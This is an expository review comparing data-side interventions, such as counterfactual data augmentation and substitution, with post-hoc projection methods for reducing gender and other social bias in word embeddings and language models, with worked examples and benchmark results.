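# Reducing bias in learned representations: changing the training data versus correcting the vectors afterwards

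## Word embeddings, the bias in them, and where one can intervene

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model learns to represent a word. Search, translation and text classification programs use these vectors because words with related meanings have vectors that are close together. Similar methods turn sentences and images into vectors. Models learn word embeddings from large collections of text, and they pick up social stereotypes along with the meanings. In several widely used embeddings, "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", while "captain" is closer to "he". There are two main kinds of remedy. Data-side interventions change the training text, for example by removing documents or swapping gendered words. Post-hoc debiasing changes the vectors or the model after training.

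Critics of correcting finished vectors argue that it hides bias from the usual tests but leaves it in the vectors, where a later program can recover it. Defenders answer that the correction removes something precisely defined and uses a small fraction of the resources needed for retraining. Researchers also disagree about whether changing the training text works any better, since a model can relearn a stereotype from words that nobody thought to change.

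### How a model learns vectors from text

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) described a widely used method that starts from a table of counts. Each row is for a word and each column for a context word, and the cell $X_{ij}$ is the number of times word j occurs near word i in the corpus. Ratios between rows capture much of the words' meaning. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. The ratio was close to 1 for "water", which is related to both, and for "fashion", which is related to neither.

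Logarithms turn ratios into differences, and differences are easy to express with vectors. GloVe therefore looks for vectors that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

$$w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j = \log X_{ij}$$

Here $w_i$ is the vector of word i, and $\tilde{w}_j$ is a second vector for word j in its role as context. The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The two b's are "bias terms" in the statistical sense. They account for how common each word is overall and have nothing to do with prejudice. Training adjusts the vectors and bias terms to reduce the squared error over the non-zero cells. Each cell has a weight of $(X_{ij}/100)^{3/4}$, capped at 1, which keeps rare, noisy pairs from counting too much and very frequent pairs from dominating.

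A vocabulary may contain hundreds of thousands of words, while a vector usually has a few hundred entries. The vectors can therefore only approximate the table of counts, and words with similar rows end up with similar vectors. The other well-known family, word2vec, learns to predict words from their neighbours in the text. Pennington and colleagues showed that the objective of its skip-gram version can be rewritten as a sum over the same table, so a skew in the counts affects both kinds of embedding.

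A few invented counts show how "engineer" comes to lie nearer "he" than "she".

| Word | Times near "his" | Times near "her" | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 800 | 100 | 2.08 |
| she | 100 | 800 | −2.08 |
| engineer | 80 | 20 | 1.39 |
| nurse | 20 | 80 | −1.39 |
| receptionist | 10 | 40 | −1.39 |

Subtracting GloVe's equation for the column "her" from the one for "his" cancels the row word's bias term, and also the context words' bias terms if the two words are equally common. This leaves $w_i \cdot (\tilde{w}_{his} - \tilde{w}_{her}) = \log(X_{i,his}/X_{i,her})$, so the last column of the table determines each word's position along the line from "her" to "his". "Engineer" is 0.69 from "he" and 3.47 from "she". Other columns, such as "bridge" or "turbine", move "engineer" away from both pronouns about equally, so it stays closer to "he".

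Word vectors capture indirect associations, which run through third words, as well as direct ones, so simple counts of word pairs can mislead. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to spell out what they find unusual. Yet *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that the vector for "nurse" lies closer to "female". *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) traced indirect associations back to the corpus by identifying the New York Times articles that most affected how strongly an embedding tied science to men and the arts to women. Some of these articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms of them. Editing only the sentences that pair a gendered word with an occupation will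 miss such indirect associations.

GloVe and word2vec produce static embeddings, with one fixed vector per word. Contextual models such as BERT and GPT-2 compute a new vector each time a word occurs, based on the surrounding text. They first learn to predict words from their context in a very large corpus, a stage called pretraining. Developers then often train them further for a particular task. Such a model has no single vector for "nurse" to correct. Its associations are spread across the network's weights and appear in both its vectors and the probabilities it assigns to words.

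### Direct and indirect bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues separated words that have a gender by definition, such as "brother" and "queen", from words that do not, such as "nurse" and "shoes". Direct bias means that a neutral word lies closer to explicitly male words than to female ones, or the reverse. To measure it they took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", computed the difference within each pair, and extracted the single line that accounts for most of what the ten differences share. This line is the gender direction, g. The direct bias of an embedding is then the average overlap between g and the neutral words N:

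$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w, g)|^c$$

The cosine is 0 for a word at right angles to g and 1 or −1 for a word that lies along it. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. When c is near 0, even a slight overlap with g counts almost as much as a complete one. With c at 1, a word2vec embedding trained on Google News scored 0.08 over 327 occupations.

Indirect bias means that neutral words cluster together because they share a gender stereotype. In the invented table, "nurse" and "receptionist" have the same ratio, which alone brings their vectors closer, whatever else the two jobs have in common. In the Google News embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". To estimate how much of this kind of similarity comes from gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed each vector's component along g, rescaled the remainder to the vector's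 original length, and measured how much the similarity fell. It fell by 67 per cent for "receptionist" and "softball", but rose by 1 per cent for "pitcher" and "softball".

They also warned that two words can both lean male and still be close for another reason, as "mathematician" and "geometry" are because both concern mathematics. The estimate is also limited because it attributes to gender only the similarity that lies along one line, so it counts any effect of a shared stereotype elsewhere in the vectors as legitimate similarity.

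### What the usual measures capture and miss

The simplest measure is a word's projection onto the he-minus-she direction. When Bolukbasi and colleagues computed this for occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end. The projections correlated with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is (rank correlation 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also agreed well between the Google News vectors and GloVe vectors trained on web pages (0.81). This measure misses indirect bias, because a word can have a projection of zero while all its nearest neighbours are jobs that people associate with women.

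Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, proposed the measure that later work uses most, in a paper that *Science* published in 2017. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adapts a psychological test in which people sort words faster when the pairings match their associations. WEAT takes two sets of target words, X and Y, for instance career words and family words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, for instance male and female names. Each target word w gets a score for how much closer it lies to A than to B:

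$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size compares the two target sets, in units of the spread of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

A d of zero means no difference, and d cannot exceed 2 when the target sets are the same size. On GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl of 840 billion words, Caliskan and colleagues obtained 1.81 for career versus family, 1.06 for mathematics versus the arts, and 1.24 for science versus the arts. In all three tests, the male terms were associated with the first subject of the pair.

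Because d is scaled by the spread, a large value shows that the two sets are cleanly separated, but the differences in distance may be small. With so few words, a large d also may not be statistically significant, as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) notes. The result depends heavily on the choice of words. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) proves that WEAT systematically overestimates bias and shows that, with contrived attribute sets, almost any word can appear gendered relative to another. Brunet and colleagues found that the result varies between training runs on identical text (0.957 ± 0.150 on a small Wikipedia corpus) and that rare words such as "hers" affect it disproportionately. WEAT also does not measure what happens when a program uses the vectors. Caliskan and colleagues built it to show that human associations leave traces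 in text. According to *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), researchers only later began using it to predict bias in embeddings, on rather loose reasoning.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as gender, from vectors. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, while a nonlinear probe adds one or more layers and can detect more complex patterns. Probes can find traces of a property that projection and WEAT miss, because researchers don't have to specify in advance where to look. When a probe fails, the property may be absent or the probe may be too weak. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the worry that a large probe can succeed by learning the task itself, with little help from the vectors. Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), includes the criticism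 that even a sound result is only a correlation. A model can carry information about gender that none of its later steps use, so a probe cannot establish that gender influences a decision.

For language models, two benchmarks from 2020 test preferences between sentences. StereoSet, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion. One item gives the sentence "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" with the options "soft", "determined" and the unrelated "fish". The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model rates the stereotyped option above the anti-stereotyped one, and 50 is neutral. A model that chose at random would also score 50. Nadeem and colleagues therefore recorded how often a model prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one (the language-modelling score, lms) and combined the two:

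$$icat = lms \times \frac{\min(ss,\ 100-ss)}{50}$$

A model with a language-modelling score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 72, and one that picks at random gets 50. The combined score matters for debiasing because a method can bring the stereotype score to 50 simply by damaging the model.

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as a remark about a "female" or a "male" astrophysicist. The researchers hide the shared words one at a time, add up the log probabilities that the model gives them, and count how often the more stereotyped sentence scores higher. Scoring only the shared words prevents a sentence from scoring higher just because it contains a common name like John, a weakness they saw in StereoSet's scoring. BERT scored 60.5, RoBERTa 64.1 and ALBERT 67.0, where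 50 is again the ideal. Crowd workers recruited to check samples of both datasets accepted 80 per cent of the CrowS-Pairs examples and 62 per cent of the StereoSet examples.

Both scores count preferences without measuring their strength, and strong preferences in opposite directions can cancel out to a perfect 50. American crowd workers wrote both sets, so the stereotypes are ones that people in the United States recognise. The CrowS-Pairs sentences are short and isolated, which leaves out any bias that builds up over a longer text, as *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) observes. A clean result on the two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of bias. Neither benchmark shows where in the model a stereotype is located, a gap that *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) points out for StereoSet.

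### Three meanings of "bias"

Part of the disagreement over remedies comes from how papers define "bias". *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) reviewed 304 papers and found that many never define bias formally, and that the formal definitions usually cover only one kind of bias.

In the narrowest sense, bias is a stereotype, such as an association between "nurse" and "she" that the meaning of "nurse" does not justify. Correcting it means weakening that association while keeping the one between "queen" and "she", which is part of what "queen" means. Hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced in 2016, aims to do this.

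Bias can also reflect the world accurately. Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender association of 50 occupation words with the share of women in those jobs in American labour statistics and found a correlation of 0.90. They argued that the same association would do harm in a program that rates job applicants but would be useful to a historian of job advertisements. On this view, the vectors can stay as they are, and the rules for using them should be corrected instead. They regarded debiasing as "fairness through blindness", which deprives a system of knowledge and lets prejudice return through proxies. Narayanan repeated the point in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, arguing for an explicit way to decide which uses of an association are acceptable.

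The broadest definition of bias includes any recoverable trace of gender, whether or not it is a stereotype. The remedy is then to erase gender from the vectors, and the natural test is whether a probe can still recover it. Erasure can remove useful information that the selective remedy tries to keep. For example, a translation program may need the information that Amy is usually a woman's name. A method can do well under one of these definitions and fail under another, and some disagreements in the literature are between people using different definitions.

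### Where one can intervene

Developers can intervene in four places, the first of which is the corpus. GloVe's co-occurrence table is the sum of the tables for the individual documents, so removing a document subtracts its counts, and swapping, balancing or reweighting text changes the counts. In the invented example, adding a copy of every sentence with the gendered words exchanged would leave "engineer" with 100 occurrences beside each pronoun. The second place is the training objective, where a developer can add a penalty for unwanted associations without changing the text. The third is the finished vectors, which a developer can transform with a fixed formula. The last is the system that uses the vectors. Caliskan and colleagues found that Google Translate turned Turkish sentences with a genderless pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse"; a translation program could offer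 both pronouns without changing its vectors.

Where someone can intervene depends on what they control. Bolukbasi et al. and Caliskan et al. both worked with vectors that others had trained and released. A user in that position can transform the vectors or change the system that uses them, but cannot change the corpus they were trained on.

Methods for reducing bias differ in what they change (data or vectors) and when they change it (before or after pretraining), and discussions of the two remedies often conflate these differences. Swapping words in a corpus and then training a model from scratch changes the data before pretraining. Projecting out a gender direction changes the vectors after pretraining. A developer can also train a finished language model further on swapped text, which changes the data after the model has already learned the original associations. If this method does worse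 than projection in a comparison, the result is little evidence of how a model trained on balanced text from the start would perform.

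## How projection methods take out a gender direction

A projection method finds a gender direction in the vector space, then subtracts the component along it from a word's vector. Most of these methods follow the hard debiasing of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and the later ones usually change one of its steps. Hard debiasing takes a trained embedding and some word lists, and returns a vector with the same number of dimensions for every word.

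### Finding the direction

A single pair such as "man" and "woman" gives an unreliable direction, because words have other uses. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and a legislator can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. To check the pairs, they asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition and others that are male or female by stereotype. For each pair, the researchers then guessed a word's gender by which member of the pair was closer to it. The guesses agreed with the workers for 75 to 93 per cent of the words, depending on the pair.

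The next step combines the ten pairs. Let $D_i$ be a pair and $\mu_i$ the midpoint of its two vectors. The method adds up how the words deviate from their midpoints,

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{w \in D_i} (w-\mu_i)(w-\mu_i)^{\top}$$

and takes the first principal component of the result, the line along which the deviations are largest, as the gender direction g. In the Google News embedding the first component explained far more of the variation than any other, whereas ten random vectors show only a gradual decline from one component to the next. The formula also allows several directions, which together span a "bias subspace" B, but for gender the researchers kept one.

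### Sorting the vocabulary

The method next sorts gendered words from neutral ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions of 26,377 common words for terms like "female" and "husband", and selected by hand 218 words that are gendered by definition. They then trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, to recognise such words from their vectors. This produced a list of 6,449 gendered words from the full vocabulary of three million words and phrases, and the method treats the rest as neutral.

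The classifier was about 95 per cent accurate when gendered and neutral words counted equally. Its F-score, which falls when a classifier misses gendered words or flags neutral ones, was only 0.63. Gendered words are so rare that even a small error rate among neutral words produces many false entries. The hand-made list also involved judgement. It includes "beard", "diva" and "housewife" but leaves out clothing, on the grounds that people of any gender may wear any garment.

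### Neutralising and equalising

Neutralising removes the gender component from each neutral word and stretches the remainder back to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w - w_B}{\lVert w - w_B \rVert}, \qquad w_B = (w \cdot g)\,g$$

Three invented vectors of length 1 illustrate the method: he = (0.6, 0.8, 0), she = (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and nurse = (−0.48, 0.64, 0.6). Similarity is the dot product, so "nurse" has a similarity of 0.22 to "he" and 0.80 to "she". The two pronouns differ only in the first entry, so the gender direction is g = (1, 0, 0). Removing that entry from "nurse" leaves (0, 0.64, 0.6), which has length 0.88, and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0, 0.73, 0.68). Its similarity to each pronoun is now 0.58.

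This works because "he" and "she" are mirror images. Other pairs also differ in ways that g does not capture. Suppose that grandfather = (0.28, 0.96, 0) and grandmother = (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64). The neutralised "nurse" is still closer to "grandmother" (0.79) than to "grandfather" (0.70). Equalising deals with such pairs. For a set E of matching words with mean $\mu$, it computes

$$\nu = \mu - \mu_B, \qquad w' = \nu + \sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;\frac{w_B-\mu_B}{\lVert w_B-\mu_B\rVert}$$

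Outside the gender direction, both words move to their shared average $\nu$. Along g, they move to equal distances on opposite sides of zero, far enough out to restore length 1. The vectors for the two grandparents become (0.62, 0.72, 0.32) and (−0.62, 0.72, 0.32), and "nurse" has a similarity of 0.74 to each. The formula subtracts $\mu_B$ because both members of a pair can lie on the same side of zero. In the Google News vectors, "male" and "female" both lay on the female side, and without the subtraction the formula would have given them the same vector.

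After both steps, every neutral word is exactly as close to one member of an equalised pair as to the other. But the steps also remove real differences within pairs, such as the legal sense of "grandfather".

### The original evaluation

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the embedding to generate pairs of words that differ in the way "she" and "he" do, and asked ten crowd workers to judge each of the top 150. Before debiasing, a majority judged 19 per cent of the pairs to be stereotyped, including the pair "sewing" and "carpentry". Hard debiasing reduced the share to 6 per cent, while the number of appropriate pairs, such as "queen" and "king", stayed about the same. The debiased embedding also completed the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse".

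The fall is weaker evidence than it appears, because it follows largely from the formulas. After equalising, "she" and "he" differ only along g, and after neutralising, no two neutral words differ along g. A pair of neutral words therefore scores zero as an analogy and cannot reach the top of the list. Each of the nine pairs that a majority still found stereotyped, such as "hostess" and "bartender" or "diva" and "superstar", contains one of the 218 words that the method deliberately left gendered.

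Three standard benchmarks tested whether the vectors were still useful. Two compare vector similarities with human ratings, and the third uses analogy puzzles. On the full embedding, the similarity scores went from 76.1 to 76.5 and from 70.0 to 69.7, and the analogy score stayed at 71.2. The researchers had no ground truth for indirect bias and gave only an example. On the line between "softball" and "football", baseball terms such as "infielder" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress" among the occupations nearest "softball", but "bookkeeper" moved only from second to fourth.

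### Changing how much to remove, and from which words

Soft debiasing, from the same 2016 paper, avoids erasing the differences within pairs. It looks for one linear transformation T of the whole space that balances two aims:

$$\min_T \; \lVert (TW)^{\top}(TW) - W^{\top}W \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert (TN)^{\top}(TB) \rVert_F^2$$

W holds all the word vectors and N holds the neutral ones. The first term penalises changes in the similarities between words, and the second penalises any gender component left in neutral words. A very large λ gives the same result as neutralising. With λ at 0.2, soft debiasing removed fewer stereotyped analogies than hard debiasing.

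Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, dropped the word classifier and the equalising step. Their linear projection subtracts the gender component from every word vector, including those for "he" and "queen", which reduces a 300-dimensional embedding to 299 dimensions. They also found a gender direction without matched pairs, by averaging the vectors for ten common male names and for ten common female names and taking the difference. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the one from word pairs. The table gives their results on GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, using the direction from word pairs.

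| Measure | Original | Hard debiasing | Linear projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession analogies answered with a synonym or plural | 0.128 | 0.145 | 0.283 |
| WEAT, career and family (0 is neutral) | 1.623 | 1.221 | 1.233 |
| Similarity benchmark (WordSim-353) | 0.637 | 0.537 | 0.627 |
| Google analogy benchmark | 0.623 | 0.561 | 0.565 |

Projection does better in the first row partly because "man" and "woman" nearly coincide once they lose their gender components, so "man is to woman as doctor is to what?" becomes a search for the word nearest to "doctor". The third row also calls for caution, because Bolukbasi and colleagues saw a drop of less than half a point out of 100 on the same benchmark, compared with ten points here. Dev and Phillips also print a different formula for equalising, so their column for hard debiasing may describe a somewhat different method. Finally, the table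 does not show that projecting every word can break analogies that ought to hold, such as king to queen, a problem that *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* points out.

### Keeping gender where it belongs

The classifier is a weak point of hard debiasing, because a stereotyped word that it mistakes for a gendered one never gets corrected. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, raised this problem, and added that fields such as medicine sometimes need the gender information that projection destroys. Their answer, GN-GloVe, changes the training objective, so it is neither a data-side intervention nor post-hoc debiasing. It reserves one entry of each vector, $w^{(g)}$, for gender and keeps the rest, $w^{(a)}$, free of it. Training minimises

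$$J = J_G + \lambda_d J_D + \lambda_e J_E, \qquad J_E = \sum_{w \in N} \left(v_g \cdot w^{(a)}\right)^2$$

$J_G$ is GloVe's ordinary error. $J_D$ pushes words that are male by definition away from words that are female by definition in the vector entry reserved for gender. $J_E$ penalises gender-neutral words for any overlap with $v_g$, the average difference between male and female words in the remaining entries. A user who wants no gender information can delete the reserved entry.

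Zhao and colleagues built a set of 440 questions, called SemBias, to test whether the vectors distinguish definitions from stereotypes. The task in each is to pick which of four word pairs best matches "he" and "she". One pair is gendered by definition ("waiter" and "waitress") and one by stereotype ("doctor" and "nurse"). GN-GloVe chose the definitional pair 97.7 per cent of the time, hard debiasing 84.1 per cent and plain GloVe 80.2 per cent. On 40 questions whose definitional pairs GN-GloVe had not seen in training, GN-GloVe scored 75 per cent, hard debiasing 25 per cent and plain GloVe 57.5 per cent. Hard debiasing did worse than no debiasing on these questions, which would be expected if it had neutralised words that are gendered by definition. But it removed more of the gender component from occupations, reducing their average projection from 0.080 to 0.019, compared with 0.052 for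 GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe also needs the corpus and a full training run.

Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, pursued the same goal with finished vectors. They sorted example words into four classes instead of two: feminine, masculine, neutral and stereotyped. "Bikini" may then keep its association with women while "nurse" loses it. An autoencoder, a network that re-encodes each vector and then tries to reconstruct the original, learns the new embedding. Its training rewards four things:

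- two small networks can still recognise feminine and masculine words from the new vectors;
- neutral and stereotyped words are at right angles to the gender direction;
- words outside the feminine and masculine lists do not register as gendered;
- the original vector can be reconstructed.

The reconstruction loss had a weight of 1 and the other loss terms had weights of 0.0001 each, because higher weights on those terms damaged the vectors. On SemBias, the method scored 84.3 per cent with ordinary GloVe vectors, about the same as hard debiasing, but it reached 65 per cent on the 40 unseen questions.

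### A cleaner direction, and more than two groups

Hard debiasing works only as well as its estimate of g, and word frequency distorts that estimate. Wang, Lin and colleagues showed this in *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) by adding copies of sentences containing "boy" to a corpus and retraining GloVe. The length of the difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8 per cent, while that between "man" and "woman" changed by 1.8 per cent. The angle between the boy–girl difference and the other gender pairs also shifted, although the meaning of "boy" had not changed.

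Their method therefore removes a frequency direction before it removes the gender direction. It computes the principal components (the main directions of variation) of the whole embedding, then tries deleting each in turn and applying hard debiasing. For each trial, an algorithm then sorts the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters. The method keeps the deletion that makes the clusters match gender least well. For GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, this was the second principal component. Because the method uses clustering to choose the direction, a good clustering score afterwards is not independent evidence that it works.

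Race and religion have more than two groups, so they have no single difference like he minus she. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, replaced the pairs with sets of three or more matching words, such as one for each religion. As before, they subtracted each set's mean, but they kept several principal components instead of one. Neutralising and equalising then work as they do for gender. They tested this on word2vec vectors trained on about 56 million sentences by American Reddit users. They measured the average cosine distance between group words and stereotypes, where 1 means no association. Hard debiasing raised this distance from 0.892 to 0.925 for race and from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion.

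A word's position along the gender direction shows whether it leans female or male. The extension to three religions uses a subspace with no such ends, so the size of a word's bias component does not show which religion the word favours. The word lists also came from studies of American stereotypes and may not suit other countries.

### Carrying the idea to contextual models

Contextual models have no fixed table of vectors to correct. Sent-Debias, by Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, applies projection to the vector that a model produces for a whole sentence. It has four steps:

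1. Choose pairs such as "man" and "woman", or triples for religion.
2. Find natural sentences that contain one of these words, and make a copy with the matching word in its place. The sentences came from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, a television comedy and spoken video reviews.
3. Run all the sentences through the model and extract the first k principal components, $v_1$ to $v_k$.
4. Subtract the projection onto these components from every new sentence vector h:

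$$\hat{h} = h - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (h \cdot v_j)\,v_j$$

The method skips equalising because nobody can list all the sentence pairs that ought to match. Nobody can list all the neutral sentences either, so the method removes gender from "she gave birth to me" as well as from "I am a doctor".

On six versions of WEAT for sentences, the average effect size in BERT fell from 0.354 to 0.256. With artificial templates such as "This is a ___" in place of natural sentences, it was 0.298, so the variety of natural sentences helped. But the effect on one of the career and family tests went from 0.11 to −0.44, a larger bias in the opposite direction. Accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell from 92.7 to 89.1 per cent. Liang and colleagues had to estimate the subspace again each time they trained BERT further for a new task.

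Context-Debias, from Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, trains the model further until its own vectors satisfy the condition that projection would impose. For each gendered word a, the method averages the word's vectors over many sentences to get a fixed vector $v_i(a)$ in layer i. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce

$$L = \alpha \sum_{t,\,x,\,a} \left(v_i(a) \cdot E_i(t,x)\right)^2 + \beta \sum_{w,\,x,\,i} \lVert E_i(w,x) - E_i^{\text{pre}}(w,x) \rVert^2$$

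$E_i(t,x)$ is the vector of a stereotyped word t, such as "doctor", in sentence x. The second term keeps the vectors in sentences with gendered words close to their original values. The first term pushes "doctor" to right angles with "he" and with "she" separately, whereas hard debiasing does so only with the difference between them. In the worked example, "nurse" would lose both its first and second entries, even though the two pronouns share the second.

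Applying the loss to every layer worked best. BERT's scores on three sentence tests of gender bias went from 1.04, 0.18 and 0.81 to 0.68, −0.09 and 0.60, but the two that had been statistically significant remained so. BERT's average score on five language tasks barely changed (75.8 to 74.9), but RoBERTa's fell from 80.6 to 68.7. Training RoBERTa in the same way on randomly chosen words lowered its score to 66.5, which suggests that the further training caused the drop, not removing gender information.

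### Why the method appealed, and what it assumes

Projection takes a few lines of linear algebra and needs no corpus or retraining, and the corrected vectors can be used directly in an existing program. Avoiding retraining was mainly a convenience for static embeddings, since a single machine can retrain GloVe in a few hours. It mattered more for contextual models. Liang and colleagues noted that training BERT or GPT took hundreds of machines several weeks, so developers could not retrain whenever someone discovered a new bias. Under certain conditions, projection is mathematically equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus.

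The method assumes that bias lies in a small linear subspace and that a short list of words is enough to find it. In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) tested the linearity assumption by building a version of hard debiasing that can remove curved structure. It uses kernels, functions that implicitly map vectors into a much larger space. With five kinds of kernel, the new version did about as well as the linear one on WEAT, professions and indirect bias, and they concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the bias. The result is evidence against only the kinds of curved structure they tested. It does not show that the linear method removes all the bias, and stereotyped words still cluster together after hard debiasing.

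The evidence is mixed on how many directions encode gender. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) reports about one important gender direction in word vectors and says the rest hardly differ from random ones. Yet Manzini and colleagues found that removing more components weakened the clustering that survived debiasing, which would not happen if the first few had captured everything. Newer text-embedding models need to be checked separately, and *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (2024) proposes a way to measure whether a single vector captures a concept such as gender in them.

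The word lists are the most fragile part of these methods. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a replication study, examined an earlier paper's claim that a bias subspace changes with the words on the list, how they are paired and even their order. Context-Debias also depends on its word lists and may not work for words outside them, as Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) note in *How Far Can It Go?*. Later erasure methods such as INLP and LEACE use labelled examples, rather than a few word pairs, to learn what to remove. Languages with grammatical gender are also difficult, because most nouns carry a gender marker whatever they mean. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) considered it unclear whether hard debiasing or GN-GloVe could work for them.

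## How training data is removed, swapped, balanced and reweighted

A developer can change the training data by deleting text, swapping the gendered words in it, or giving some of it more weight. Most of these interventions need a word list, as projection does, but they apply it to sentences rather than to trained vectors, and changing a word in a sentence can break the grammar or make a statement false.

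### Removing text

In selective removal, a developer scores each sentence or document for how stereotyped it is, deletes those that score above a threshold, and trains the model on the rest. The score can come from a word list, a classifier, or an estimate of each document's influence on a measure such as WEAT. In the invented corpus of the first section, "engineer" occurs 80 times near "his" and 20 times near "her". Deleting 60 of the sentences with "his" makes the counts equal, but it also removes whatever else those sentences contained about engineering.

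A blunter approach deletes every mention of a group. The model then learns no stereotypes about the group by name, but it learns nothing else about the group either. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, studied the equivalent for tables of personal data. Their "suppression" method deletes a sensitive column, such as sex, and the columns most correlated with it. Deleting the sex column alone did not always stop a classifier from discriminating, because other columns can act as proxies, a problem they called the redlining effect. Listing everything to delete is even harder for text, because almost any word can be a proxy.

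### Swapping words in a copy of the corpus

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) deletes nothing. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, described it as follows:

1. Compile a two-way dictionary of gendered pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress".
2. Copy every training example x, and replace each listed word in the copy with its partner to get c(x).
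3. Give the copy the same label y as the original.
4. Train on the originals and the copies together:

$$D' = D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x,y) \in D\}$$

One task was coreference resolution, working out which words refer to the same person. The label for "The doctor ran because he is late" links "he" to "the doctor". The label for the gender-swapped copy links "she" to "the doctor", so the model gains nothing by treating the pronouns differently. A language model trains on the extra text without labels.

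The second step is harder in English because "her" can correspond to either "his" or "him". "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him", but a dictionary with only one counterpart for "her" gets one of the two wrong. Lu and colleagues chose between "his" and "him" using part-of-speech tags, which mark each word's grammatical role.

Names are harder to handle because swapping gendered words would turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". Lu and colleagues therefore left a gendered word unchanged if it referred to the same person as a proper name. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) objected in *It's All in the Name* that this rule can strengthen a bias. In their example, a text about Tom continues "He is a successful and powerful executive". Because "he" refers to Tom, the rule leaves it unchanged in the copy, so the corpus now links "he" to "executive"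 twice.

Whether the bias grows depends on the rest of the corpus. Suppose ten sentences mention executives: six are about named men, one is about an unnamed man and three are about unnamed women. "He" occurs in 70 per cent of them. After augmentation, the six sentences about named men become 12 with "he", and the other four become four with "he" and four with "she", so the share of "he" rises to 80 per cent. If the unnamed executives had been mostly men, the share would have fallen, though by less than with a full swap.

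Lu and colleagues compared the two versions on a small language model trained on 36,718 sentences. They measured how differently the model rated occupations after phrases like "He is a" and "She is a". Swapping every listed word reduced the difference by 85 per cent, and the version with the grammar and name rules reduced it by 46 per cent. Neither made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The full swap had an advantage because the researchers used the same swap to build the test sentences.

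Developers can also leave out the originals and train only on the swapped copies. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), Webster, Wang and colleagues call this one-sided CDA and used it to train pretrained models further. For the two-sided version, they pretrained a model from scratch on both originals and copies. The one-sided version changed the models' associations more but sometimes overshot, linking professions to the opposite gender.

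### Swapping in place, and swapping names

Copying also gives the corpus odd statistics. Nearly every word count becomes even, no word occurs exactly once, and the vocabulary is smaller than usual for a text of that length. Hall Maudslay and colleagues preferred not to use such text with algorithms designed for natural language. Their method, counterfactual data substitution (CDS), edits the corpus without copying it. Each document has a one-half probability of having all its gendered words swapped. Swapping them together keeps the document's pronouns consistent from one sentence to the next.

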